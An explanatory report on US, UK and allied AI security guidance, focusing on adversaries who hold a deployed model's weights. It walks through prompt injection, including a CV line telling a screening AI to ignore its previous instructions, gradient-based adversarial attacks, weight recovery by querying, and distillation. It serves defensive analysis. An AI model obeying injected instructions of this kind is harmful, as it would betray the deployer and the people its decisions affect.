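# Government AI security guidance and adversaries who have the deployed model

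## What an adversary gains by having the model

Security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand publish guidance on how organisations should protect the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they run. An adversary may have a copy of the model an organisation uses, either because someone stole it or because its developer released it for anyone to download. The adversary can then study the model for months and prepare attacks before sending anything to the organisation's system. How much the copy helps depends partly on what the defender can still keep secret.

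### Weights, inference and agents

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts until the function's outputs fit the training data. Large language models have billions of weights or more. The architecture specifies how the weights are used in the model's calculations, and anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run a working copy on their own hardware. Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference. Ordinary inference does not change the weights, so a copy stays accurate until the original changes.

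The developer trains the model, and the deployer, such as a government department, runs it inside its own organisation. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A deployer that picks one should expect its adversaries to have the same weights.

A language model by itself only produces text. In an agent, the model also chooses actions, such as searching a file store, sending an email or running a program, and carries them out through software tools. This matters for security because a deceived agent may send a confidential file to the wrong person, not just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

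Attackers usually deceive an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. Instructions and data reach a language model as one stream of text, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that the technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two". Developers can train a model to give some text priority over other text, but this is only a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wordings that overcome it.

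### Trial and error, and private study

An attacker targeting a live service looks for such wordings by sending attempts and reading the responses. Attackers who get ten attempts succeed about half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally promising, but if they were, each would have roughly a 7% chance of success, and an attacker would fail about fourteen times on average before succeeding. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, records that prompt-injection attacks succeeded less often during 2025 as developers improved their training methods.

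When an adversary can only test attacks on the live system, each failed attempt passes through the deployer's systems, where staff can log it, slow the sender down or close the account. An adversary with the weights can privately run a very large number of variants on their own machines, measure how often each one works, and bring only the best to the live system, where the first attempt anyone could notice may also be the one that succeeds.

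An adversary with a private copy can also calculate from the weights which change to an input will push the output the way they want, which they can't do with ordinary access to a service.

### A worked example

A linear classifier is about the simplest model that learns from data, and it shows the calculation in full. It takes an input x, a list of n numbers, multiplies each by its own weight and adds up the results:

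score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a scanner blocks a file when its score is above zero and allows it when the score is below zero. The adversary wants to get a blocked file through, but can change each input by at most a small amount, ε, so that the file still works.

Shifting one input by some amount changes the score by that amount times the input's weight. The most that input i can contribute is therefore ε times |wᵢ|, the size of its weight regardless of sign. To lower the score by that much, the adversary decreases the input if its weight is positive and increases it if its weight is negative. The contributions add up, so the largest possible change in the score is

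ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Here is a case with four inputs and ε = 0.1:

| Input | Weight | Value before | Contribution before | Shift | Value after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | +0.1 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| **Score** | | | **0.3** | | | **−0.5** |

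The weights have sizes 2, 1, 3 and 2, which sum to 8, so shifting each input by 0.1 can lower the score by at most 0.8. The score falls by that full amount, from 0.3 to −0.5, and the file passes. An adversary who did not know the weights would have to guess which direction to shift each input, and four of the sixteen possible combinations get the file through.

The one-in-four chance of guessing correctly shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a model takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 inputs, with every weight of size 0.1 and ε equal to 0.05. An adversary who knows the signs of the weights can move the score by 0.05 × 0.1 × 784, or 3.92. Shifts in random directions mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by 0.05 × 0.1 × √784, or 0.14. Knowing the signs makes the attack 28 times as strong, and that factor grows with the square root of the number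 of inputs.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) ran this attack on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of unaltered images wrong. After they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, it got 99% wrong, although people can still read the altered digits.

If a service returns a linear classifier's exact score, an outsider can work out the weights without having a copy. Changing one input and dividing the change in the score by the change in the input gives that input's weight. Five queries would reveal the whole scanner in the table, and 785 would reveal the image classifier. For these models, having a copy only saves the adversary some time and keeps the queries out of a log. In larger models, the effect of changing one input depends on all the others, so the same method gives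 the slope at one point rather than the whole model.

### From the linear case to language models

A neural network, the kind of model used in nearly all current AI, stacks many weighted sums with non-linear steps between them, so whether increasing a given value raises or lowers the output can vary from one input to another. For any particular input, someone with the weights can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each input value. This calculation is routine because training uses the same procedure.

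Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

shift = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

In this formula, θ is the set of weights, x is the input, y is the correct answer, J measures the model's error, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of that error with respect to the input. The adversary changes each input value by ε in whichever direction increases the error. With ε again at 0.25, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits. Training the same kind of network on both altered and ordinary images reduced the error rate on altered images to 17.9%, so a partial defence is possible, at least against this one simple attack.

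The three researchers explained their result by arguing that neural networks behave almost linearly, but that explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test that found marked non-linear behaviour even very close to an input, and more of it in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum of absolute weights therefore does not give the worst case for a deep network. An adversary with the weights does not need such a formula, because they can take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again.

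Text poses a further difficulty for the adversary because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. Attacks on images usually assume direct control over the numbers that enter the model, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) identifies language modelling and malware detection as areas where that assumption may fail. An adversary who has the weights can work around this. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, and gradients with respect to those numbers suggest which substitutions are worth trying. The adversary tests the promising ones on the copy, keeps the best and repeats.

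With language models, then, the adversary can still run a guided search instead of a blind one, but without the same guarantee. The adversary cannot use a simple sum to work out how far the output can move, and the search may fail or end in a string of gibberish that a filter would catch. A deployed system also includes things that are not in the weights, such as the deployer's instructions to the model, the documents it retrieves and the permissions of its tools. An attack tuned on the model alone may not work against the full system. A deployer would still be unwise to count on that, since the adversary can guess at the rest of the system, build a mock-up and test against it.

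### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long planned for an enemy who has the cipher system. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, at a time when the enemy could capture a codebook on the battlefield. One rule was that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Kerckhoffs's principle, as it is now known, is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system".

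The rule works because a key is small and easy to change. If the enemy learns it, the sender and receiver agree on a new one, and the captured equipment is useless again.

Carlini and colleagues brought the principle into machine learning. They argue that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may rely on a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

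Model weights are much harder to replace than a cryptographic key. A key is a few dozen bytes long, and a computer can generate a new one instantly. The weights of a large language model fill many gigabytes, and replacing them means training again at great expense. An attack prepared on the stolen model may also still work on its replacement. Goodfellow and colleagues point to earlier findings that models with different architectures, or trained on different portions of the training data, often misclassify the same altered input. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so there is no secret to replace.

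Researchers have tried to build secret keys into models. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes a way to build different keys into copies of an image classifier, so that an attack prepared on one copy fails on another. An opponent who can observe the inputs and outputs of a keyed copy can still construct attacks on that copy. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) instead describes scrambling each image with a secret key just before it enters the model. Changing that key means retraining the model, so it is not as easy to replace as the kind of key Carlini and colleagues had in mind. Both schemes are for images, and neither gives a language model a secret that its deployer could change as quickly as a password.

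The secrets a deployer can change overnight are outside the model: passwords, encryption keys, and the credentials an agent's tools use to open files and accounts. An AI system built on Kerckhoffs's principle would have to stay acceptably safe even if its weights were published, so it would have to rely on those secrets and on firm limits on what the model may do.

### The agencies and their changes of name

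Much of the relevant guidance comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity for the US government. In September 2023, its director at the time, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center (Associated Press, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). A news report quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *NSA AI Security Center* traces the center to an NSA study that identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge.

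The centre published its first guidance in April 2024 (NSA, 2024). It is for defence contractors and owners of National Security Systems, government systems that handle classified or military information, who deploy AI that somebody else developed. The centre's partners on it were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The United States and these four countries have shared intelligence for decades, and their agencies often publish advice together.

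The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and has an AI centre. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its work includes evaluating American and foreign models, and its page on NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

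The latest names come from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that SI means whatever US law already defined as AI, although the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. By 20 October the NSA's centre was issuing guidance as the Super Intelligence Security Center. Searches for American documents on this subject therefore need both sets of terms, and "SI" in a recent document does not imply a system more capable than people.

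Protection against theft is still part of the centre's remit under its new name. NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines SI security as practices that protect training data, models and abilities from digital attacks, theft and damage.

Most of this guidance is voluntary. In the October release, NSA and the other agencies that wrote the practices "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt them (NSA, 2026). The NIST centre's tasks are to help industry develop voluntary standards and to reach voluntary agreements with developers. A contract or a department's own rules can make this advice binding, but otherwise a deployer may ignore some or all of it without breaking any rule.

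## What the guidance says about stolen weights

A deployer who expects an adversary to have its model needs to know how to guard the weights, how someone with a copy could attack the running system, and how to keep operating after a theft. Western security agencies have published detailed advice on guarding weights, but only a few sentences on what a thief could do with them and hardly anything on what to do after a theft.

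The UK NCSC and CISA published the earliest of the main documents, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, in November 2023 with partners in 16 other countries. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) expands on the guidelines' advice about deployment and operation. In January 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) added a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the European standards body ETSI later turned into a technical specification, TS 104 223. NSA and its partners issued an information sheet on AI data security in May 2025. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and seven partner agencies, including NSA, updated a sheet on AI supply chains in March 2026. The sheet's New Zealand edition is NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*.

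Two American texts are more directly relevant to theft. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) is a September advisory. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is a law on defence contracts, part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The incident practices that NSA and its partners released in October 2026 cover agents that act outside their user's intent but exclude actions that an adversary directs.

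| Document | Protecting the weights | What a thief could do to the deployed system | What to do once the weights are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK NCSC, development guidelines, 2023 | Access controls and standard security | Rebuild the model's functions or its training data | General incident plans |
| NSA, deployment guidance, 2024 | The most detailed advice of the group | Little, with the emphasis on what weights cost to produce | General detection and containment |
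| DSIT, code of practice, 2025, with ETSI TS 104 223 | Access controls on models and data | Attacks that expose training data | General incident and recovery plans |
| NSA and partners, data security sheet, 2025 | Concerns data, not weights | Concerns tampering with data | Outside its subject |
| NCSC-NZ, supply-chain sheet, 2026 | Checks against tampering | Extract training data | Incident reports from suppliers, with nothing specific to weights |
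| NSA, CISA and FBI, distillation advisory, 2026 | Protects a model's abilities from copying through its outputs | Build a competing model faster and more cheaply | Addressed to AI companies |
| U.S. Congress, section 1513, 2025 | Orders a security framework that covers weights | Ties security to the risks of theft, without listing attacks | Incident reporting procedures |

### The April 2024 guidance

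NSA and its partners wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat and the value of the system are both high. The guidance covers a department that runs a downloaded model in its own data centre, but not one that pays to use a company's hosted model. In the hosted case, the company holds the weights, so the department has none to guard.

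The agencies advise deployers to encrypt stored weights and keep the encryption keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without releasing them. A thief who copies the encrypted file from a disk then cannot use it. The agencies also advise deployers to keep an encrypted archive copy of each release and store its key separately, so that one break-in does not expose both the file and the key.

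Encryption in storage does not protect the weights in memory while the model is running. The system ordinarily has to decrypt them for the processor to use, so an intruder who controls the machine may be able to copy them. To reduce this risk, NSA's guidance also recommends running models inside containers or virtual machines, which separate one program from the rest of the system, and allowing network connections only from an approved list. It further recommends turning off communication features the hardware does not need and protecting the hardware against side channels, which are physical traces, such as power use, that reveal what a machine is computing.

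For human access to the weights, the agencies recommend two-person control and two-person integrity. Nobody can reach the weights alone, and each of the two people must be able to notice a wrong step by the other. This is a strong defence against a single corrupt administrator, but it does much less against an intruder who takes over the server that runs the model, since that server already has permission to read the weights.

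The agencies also tell deployers to "aggressively isolate" stored weights in a protected vault, in a separate and highly restricted part of the network, or in a hardware security module. These modules usually hold cryptographic keys and have little room for files of many gigabytes, so the vault or the restricted network is more practical for a large language model.

Other programs send a model inputs and receive its outputs through its application programming interface (API). NSA and its partners also advise that the API return only the minimum data a task requires, "to inhibit model inversion". Inversion usually means working back from outputs to the training data, but returning less data also slows down an outsider trying to recover the weights.

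The four-input scanner in the earlier worked example shows by how much. When it returned its exact score, five queries were enough to reveal every weight. Suppose it returns only "block" or "allow", and an outsider can vary each input freely. The outsider takes a blocked file with an unknown score s and changes input i until the answer flips. At that point the change t satisfies

s + wᵢt = 0, so wᵢ = −s/t

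Each query can halve the range containing the flip, so twenty queries narrow it by a factor of about a million. Four inputs take about 80 queries. For the blocked file in the example, the flips come at −0.15, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.15, which gives weights in the ratio 2 : −1 : 3 : −2. These match the true weights up to a common positive factor, which doesn't change any decision.

Hiding the score therefore makes the theft take about sixteen times as long in this case, and a limit on queries would slow it further. An adversary who already has the weights can compute the score on their own machine, so hiding it keeps nothing from them.

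### Assuming a breach

One passage in the April 2024 guidance could be read as covering stolen weights. The agencies advise a zero-trust approach, in which a system checks every access request, even those from inside the network. They describe this as a mindset that assumes a breach "is inevitable or has already occurred".

The guidance then advises identifying and containing the intrusion quickly. Staff can contain an intruder who is still in the network by locking an account or cutting off a server, but they can't reach a file on the adversary's own computers. The agencies never conclude that if a breach may already have happened, the intruder may already have taken the weights. The rollback they recommend restores a model that has been altered, which doesn't help if the weights have been copied.

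NSA and its partners give their reason for protecting weights at the end of the guidance. They call weights "a particularly critical component" because weights embody the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into them. A developer would naturally think this way, since a thief gets the product of an expensive process for nothing. Near the start, the guidance also warns that attackers may try to use deployed systems for malicious ends, but it does not connect that danger with having the weights.

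A model's training cost is a poor guide to how much a deployer would lose if it were stolen, so a deployer that ranks its models by cost may protect the wrong one. Suppose a benefits office spends a few hundred pounds training a small model to flag suspicious claims. The office could replace it cheaply, but a fraudster with a copy could test false claims against it until one passed. A large open-weight model may have cost millions to train, but guarding the deployer's copy keeps nothing secret because anyone can download another.

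Much of the remaining advice, including access limits, outside security tests and adversarial testing after a model changes, would help against any attacker. The agencies do not say whether the testers should have the weights. Some of the warning signs they list, such as rapid or repetitive inputs, may never appear if an adversary has practised on a private copy of the model.

The guidance advises deployers to require the system's primary developer to provide a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system and how. A deployer can insist that this account include an attacker who has the weights.

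### The British guidelines and code

The 2023 guidelines from the UK NCSC and its partners give more detail on what an attacker gains. They warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct a model's functions or its training data by acquiring the weights or by querying the system. The warning about functions matters mostly for attackers who only query the system, since anyone with the weights and the architecture already has a working copy of the model.

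Exposure of training data is a more serious danger for a government deployer. A department may fine-tune a model (train it further) on its own material, such as case files. The model can memorise some of that material, and a thief who has the weights can try to extract it for as long as they like without querying the department's system.

For very sensitive data the guidelines suggest privacy-enhancing technologies, including differential privacy, as a way to assess or limit the risk from attackers who have access to models. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. In its basic form, it requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible weights,

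P(training on D gives weights in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives weights in S)

Here ε limits the loss of privacy and is unrelated to the input shifts in the earlier example. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. The guarantee applies to the weights themselves and later analysis can't weaken it, so it still holds if the weights are stolen, which is true of very little else in these documents. The noise usually makes the model less accurate. It has to be added during training, so a deployer can use it in its own fine-tuning but can't add it to a model that arrives finished. The noise also doesn't stop an adversary from using a stolen copy to prepare prompt injections.

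The UK NCSC and its partners come closest to addressing the deployer's problem in their advice on assets. They ask organisations to recognise where access to models, prompts, logs and assessments "enables an attacker", and they include information about unsafe capabilities and failure modes among the assessments. They do not explain what an attacker could do with that access. The list is still useful because an adversary with both the weights and the test reports could skip much of the search for weaknesses. A deployer therefore has reason to guard its test reports even when the model is public.

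The guidelines call for incident plans that treat security incidents as inevitable and cover different scenarios. They also recommend offline backups, trained responders and a way to restore the system to a known good state. A deployer could include weight theft as a scenario in those plans, but would have to work out the response itself. The advice to restrict which actions an AI component can trigger would still be worth following after a theft.

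UK NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning*, which the April 2024 guidance cites on another point, includes the heading "Minimise an adversary's knowledge" and asks practitioners to understand what attackers can do with information about a system. A later version, UK NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, confirms that these ideas underpin the 2023 guidelines. Minimising an adversary's knowledge is sensible while there is something left to hide. With an open-weight model, that is the deployer's instructions, data and configuration.

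Much of this advice appears in the government's code as principles for developers and operators. DSIT consulted on the code between May and August 2024. Of those who responded, 80% endorsed the proposed intervention, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Under the code, organisations should control access to their models, prepare incident and recovery plans, and consider attacks that expose training data. ETSI's version is useful mainly to buyers, who can cite a technical specification in a contract.

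### Data and supply chains

The May 2025 sheet addresses adversaries who want to change a model by corrupting its data, whereas an adversary who has the weights benefits if the model stays the same. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), describes the sheet's aim as keeping the data that organisations use to build and run AI models secure, trustworthy and resistant to tampering. The risks it covers are unreliable data suppliers, malicious changes to data, and drift, in which live data gradually stops resembling the training data.

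The supply-chain sheet is also mostly about tampering. NCSC-NZ and the other agencies warn that a downloaded model may contain malicious code, or a backdoor that makes it misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. They recommend safer file formats, approved lists of model versions, and checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the contents do. A matching checksum shows that the deployer has the same file as the publisher, but it doesn't prevent an adversary from downloading that file too.

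The guidance does discuss what an attacker can learn from a model. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, model inversion reveals general information about the data, and extraction recovers some of its content. The guidance recommends removing sensitive details before training, and acknowledges that this limits the damage from extraction but does not prevent it. Someone who steals the weights cannot recover details that were never in the training data either. The guidance also covers evasion, in which attackers design inputs to get past systems such as spam filters, but it does not connect evasion with having a copy of the filter.

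The most useful advice here for a deployer worried about theft is to ensure that direct and third-party suppliers report incidents "upon discovery", and to put security requirements into contracts. This matters because a deployer's copy is rarely the only one. The developer has the weights, and cloud companies and other customers may have them too. A theft from any of them gives an adversary the deployer's model without leaving a trace in the deployer's logs. A contract could require the supplier to report theft of the weights, including theft from a different customer if the supplier learns of it.

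### Copying by distillation

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so it doesn't require access to the weights. In the September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this to American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) over millions of exchanges. They used shared premium subscriptions and a grey market of resellers, or "transfer stations", that get around regional restrictions and make requests hard to trace.

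The agencies treat this as a loss of commercial and national advantage. They argue that copying saves the copiers time and money and threatens "U.S. technological leadership". They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data the company acquired by distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science office had made a similar complaint about Chinese copying in an April memo to federal agencies. The agencies even list GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released with open weights, as a source for Moonshot AI.

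Distillation also matters to deployers because an adversary can use a distilled model as a surrogate, a stand-in for the target on which to prepare attacks. The adversary can compute the surrogate's gradients exactly, but they may differ from the original's, so an attack that works on the surrogate may fail on the original. The earlier finding that different models often misclassify the same altered image suggests that some attacks will carry over. An adversary with the actual weights avoids this uncertainty, at least for the model alone.

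The advisory's three actions are for AI companies, which should detect suspicious use, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with one another. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the altered answers might contain less reasoning or follow a different correct line of reasoning, and the company would not tell the account holder. SecureWorld adds that the changes could also affect legitimate customers who send many queries. A government department that runs large batches of similar requests through a hosted model might be one of them, and could ask its provider whether its account is exempt.

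SecureWorld also notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed the copying, which they say happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory is therefore weak evidence that a state is using distilled models to prepare attacks on government systems, and the agencies do not make that claim in their summary of the threat.

### What the law asks of defence contractors

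In Section 1513, which became law on 18 December 2025, the U.S. Congress directed the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI systems the department acquires, and then to change the department's acquisition rules, or take similar action, so that contractors must follow them. The section covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems under an agreement with the department. Its definition of the covered technology expressly includes model weights, along with source code, training data and details of the algorithms.

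The framework must cover theft, accidental exposure, tampering and insider threats. Congress wants security to be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks that theft or tampering would create. To apply this standard, officials have to estimate what a thief could do, which the agencies' guidance mostly does not address. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. The secretary must also weigh the benefits against the downside of slowing AI development.

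The proportionality test could lead an official to ask for little security for open-weight models. Nobody needs to steal weights that are already public, so the official might rate the risk of theft as zero, even though an adversary would already have everything a theft could have provided. The requirement to consider tampering and the wider duty to cover all relevant aspects of security would allow a correction if somebody noticed the problem.

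The section binds the secretary now, but contractors will have duties under it only when the department acts. *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The only date it set was 16 June 2026, for a progress report. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article published later in the Washington Examiner, noted that the date had passed and did not report a finished framework.

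Congress also wanted the framework to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's programme for checking its contractors' security. But on 13 July 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the programme's second phase, due to begin on 10 November. It kept the first phase, in which contractors assess themselves, and began a review to reduce costs and delays. In September officials were still going through industry comments, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). A binding rule on protecting weights therefore looks some way off.

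Section 1512 of the same act requires a security policy for all AI the department uses, including protection against unauthorised access and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its own rules), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed that the fiscal 2027 act include a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A Senate bill would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. A reporting duty could help a deployer learn of a theft, depending on whether it covers stolen weights and who receives the reports. Until such rules exist, a department that wants weights protected, or wants to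 be told if they are stolen, has to require this in its own contracts.

### How the agencies might answer

The agencies could reasonably reply that prevention comes first. Preventing a theft removes the need to respond to it, and most organisations have basic security work to finish before they plan for an adversary with a perfect copy of the model. Isolation and strict access controls also protect against tampering, so they are useful even if nobody tries to steal the model. This argument is strong for a model that only one organisation holds.

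It weakens as more organisations hold the same weights. If each of n holders independently has a probability p of losing them in a given year, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has 50 holders and each has a 1% risk of theft, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 39.5%. A deployer that makes its own copy perfectly safe lowers that chance only to 38.9%, because the other 49 copies are as exposed as before. These numbers are invented, and real risks would be neither equal nor independent, but a deployer of a widely shared model can do little alone to keep it secret. If the model is open-weight, a deployer cannot prevent adversaries from getting it, because the weights are already public.

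The agencies also refer readers elsewhere for the details of attacks. The April 2024 guidance cites ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, and the supply-chain sheet links its risks to a NIST classification that takes account of what attackers know. Readers who follow these references can find descriptions of attackers with full knowledge of a model, but they have to work out for themselves what such an attacker means for a particular deployment.

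Classified guidance may also say more, since NSA may well give the owners of National Security Systems advice that it does not publish. Outsiders cannot check this, and many civilian departments and contractors have only the public documents. There is also no obvious reason to keep the general advice secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, safeguards against an adversary with the weights should still work when the adversary has read about them.

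## Stating what the adversary knows

A threat model should state what the attacker knows, because that determines which protections the deployer can count on. A filter with secret rules may stop an attacker who has never seen it. A deployer who assumes that the attacker has a copy must show that the filter still works or rely on something else.

The agencies point to two references, NIST's classification of attacks and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which define "white-box" differently. A threat model that uses only that label may therefore not make clear whether it covers someone who has stolen the weights.

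### NIST's three categories

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by several features, including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This March 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 is the latest that NIST lists.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training, such as the number of layers). Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that these are "very strong assumptions". They say the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case and to judge possible defences.

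In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system. They may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs, but they know nothing else about how the developer trained it. The researchers call these attacks "the most practical" because the attacker needs only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

Gray-box attacks cover everything in between. The attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters (the weights), or might know the model and its parameters but not the training data. Some attackers have data that closely resembles the training data and know how the system turns a raw input, such as a program file or a bank transaction, into the numbers the model takes.

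### Where a weight thief fits

By these definitions, somebody who steals the weights and the architecture but not the training data is a gray-box attacker. So is somebody who has only read a description of the architecture, although only the thief can calculate gradients. A supplier could truthfully report that its system had withstood gray-box attacks even if its testers never had the weights. A deployer that asked for white-box testing instead might have to hand over training data, perhaps confidential case files, that a thief would not have.

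NIST's white-box category also includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defences. The model's weights do not show which filters a department has put around it, so a thief may not fully know the defences either.

Elsewhere, Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" more loosely, in a sense that includes someone who has stolen a model's weights. In their account of membership inference, white-box attackers are those who know the model's architecture and parameters. They can hardly mean that these attackers also have the training data, since there would then be nothing to infer. They also say that open-weight models offer "ready white-box access", while noting that few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details of their data sources.

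How much the missing training data matters depends on the attack. An attacker who has stolen the model can compute gradients, and so prepare deceptive inputs, without any training data, but in a privacy attack the training data is the target. It is safest to list each thing the attacker has and add NIST's category only as a summary.

### Knowledge in the generative AI chapter

NIST's document has separate chapters for predictive AI, which classifies or scores things, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The predictive chapter has a subsection on attacker knowledge. The generative chapter has subsections on stages of learning, attackers' goals and attackers' capabilities, but covers knowledge in one paragraph that refers back to the predictive chapter. That paragraph explicitly includes weights in full knowledge, while the earlier definition only implies them.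 Neither chapter makes clear how to classify an attacker who has a language model's weights but not its system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to the model.

The chapter's list of attacker capabilities is more useful for securing a language model. An attacker may control part of the training data, send queries, alter documents or web pages the model will read, or modify the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues count openly available weights as one way an attacker could gain the ability to modify a model. But an adversary who alters a private copy, for example to stop it refusing requests, does not change the copy the deployer is running. A threat model should therefore record what the adversary knows separately from what they can alter.

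Open-weight models matter even to a deployer whose own model is secret, because an adversary can use them as surrogates. Some attack strings found on an open-weight model also work on models that outsiders can reach only through an API. The deployer can say in the threat model which public models would make good surrogates, such as an earlier release from the same developer.

### Access levels in MITRE ATLAS

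MITRE (2026) organises ATLAS by tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics. MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, so a threat model that cites it should give the version.

One of the tactics is AI Model Access, in which the attacker tries to gain some level of access to a model. MITRE lists four techniques under it:

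| Technique | What the attacker has | MITRE's rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) | Use of a product with a model inside, which may reveal details in logs or metadata | Realized |
| AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | The ability to send inputs to the model and read its outputs | Realized |
| Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | Influence over the places where the system collects its data, such as a scene in front of a camera | Demonstrated |
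| Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) | The architecture, the parameters and the set of categories the model can assign | Demonstrated |

The ratings show how much evidence there is for a technique. The lowest rating in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) is Feasible, which means that the technique has worked in a research setting, and the next is Demonstrated. Realized means that the technique has been observed in real attacks, according to insidejob's *AI Model Inference API Access*, a third-party page about one of the entries.

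MITRE's definition of full access does not mention training data. Somebody who steals only a language model's weights and architecture therefore has white-box access under ATLAS but is a gray-box attacker under NIST's definitions.

MITRE has separate techniques for how attackers craft inputs, depending on their access:

- In White-Box Optimization, an attacker with full access works directly on the target model. MITRE considers the resulting inputs the most effective against that model.
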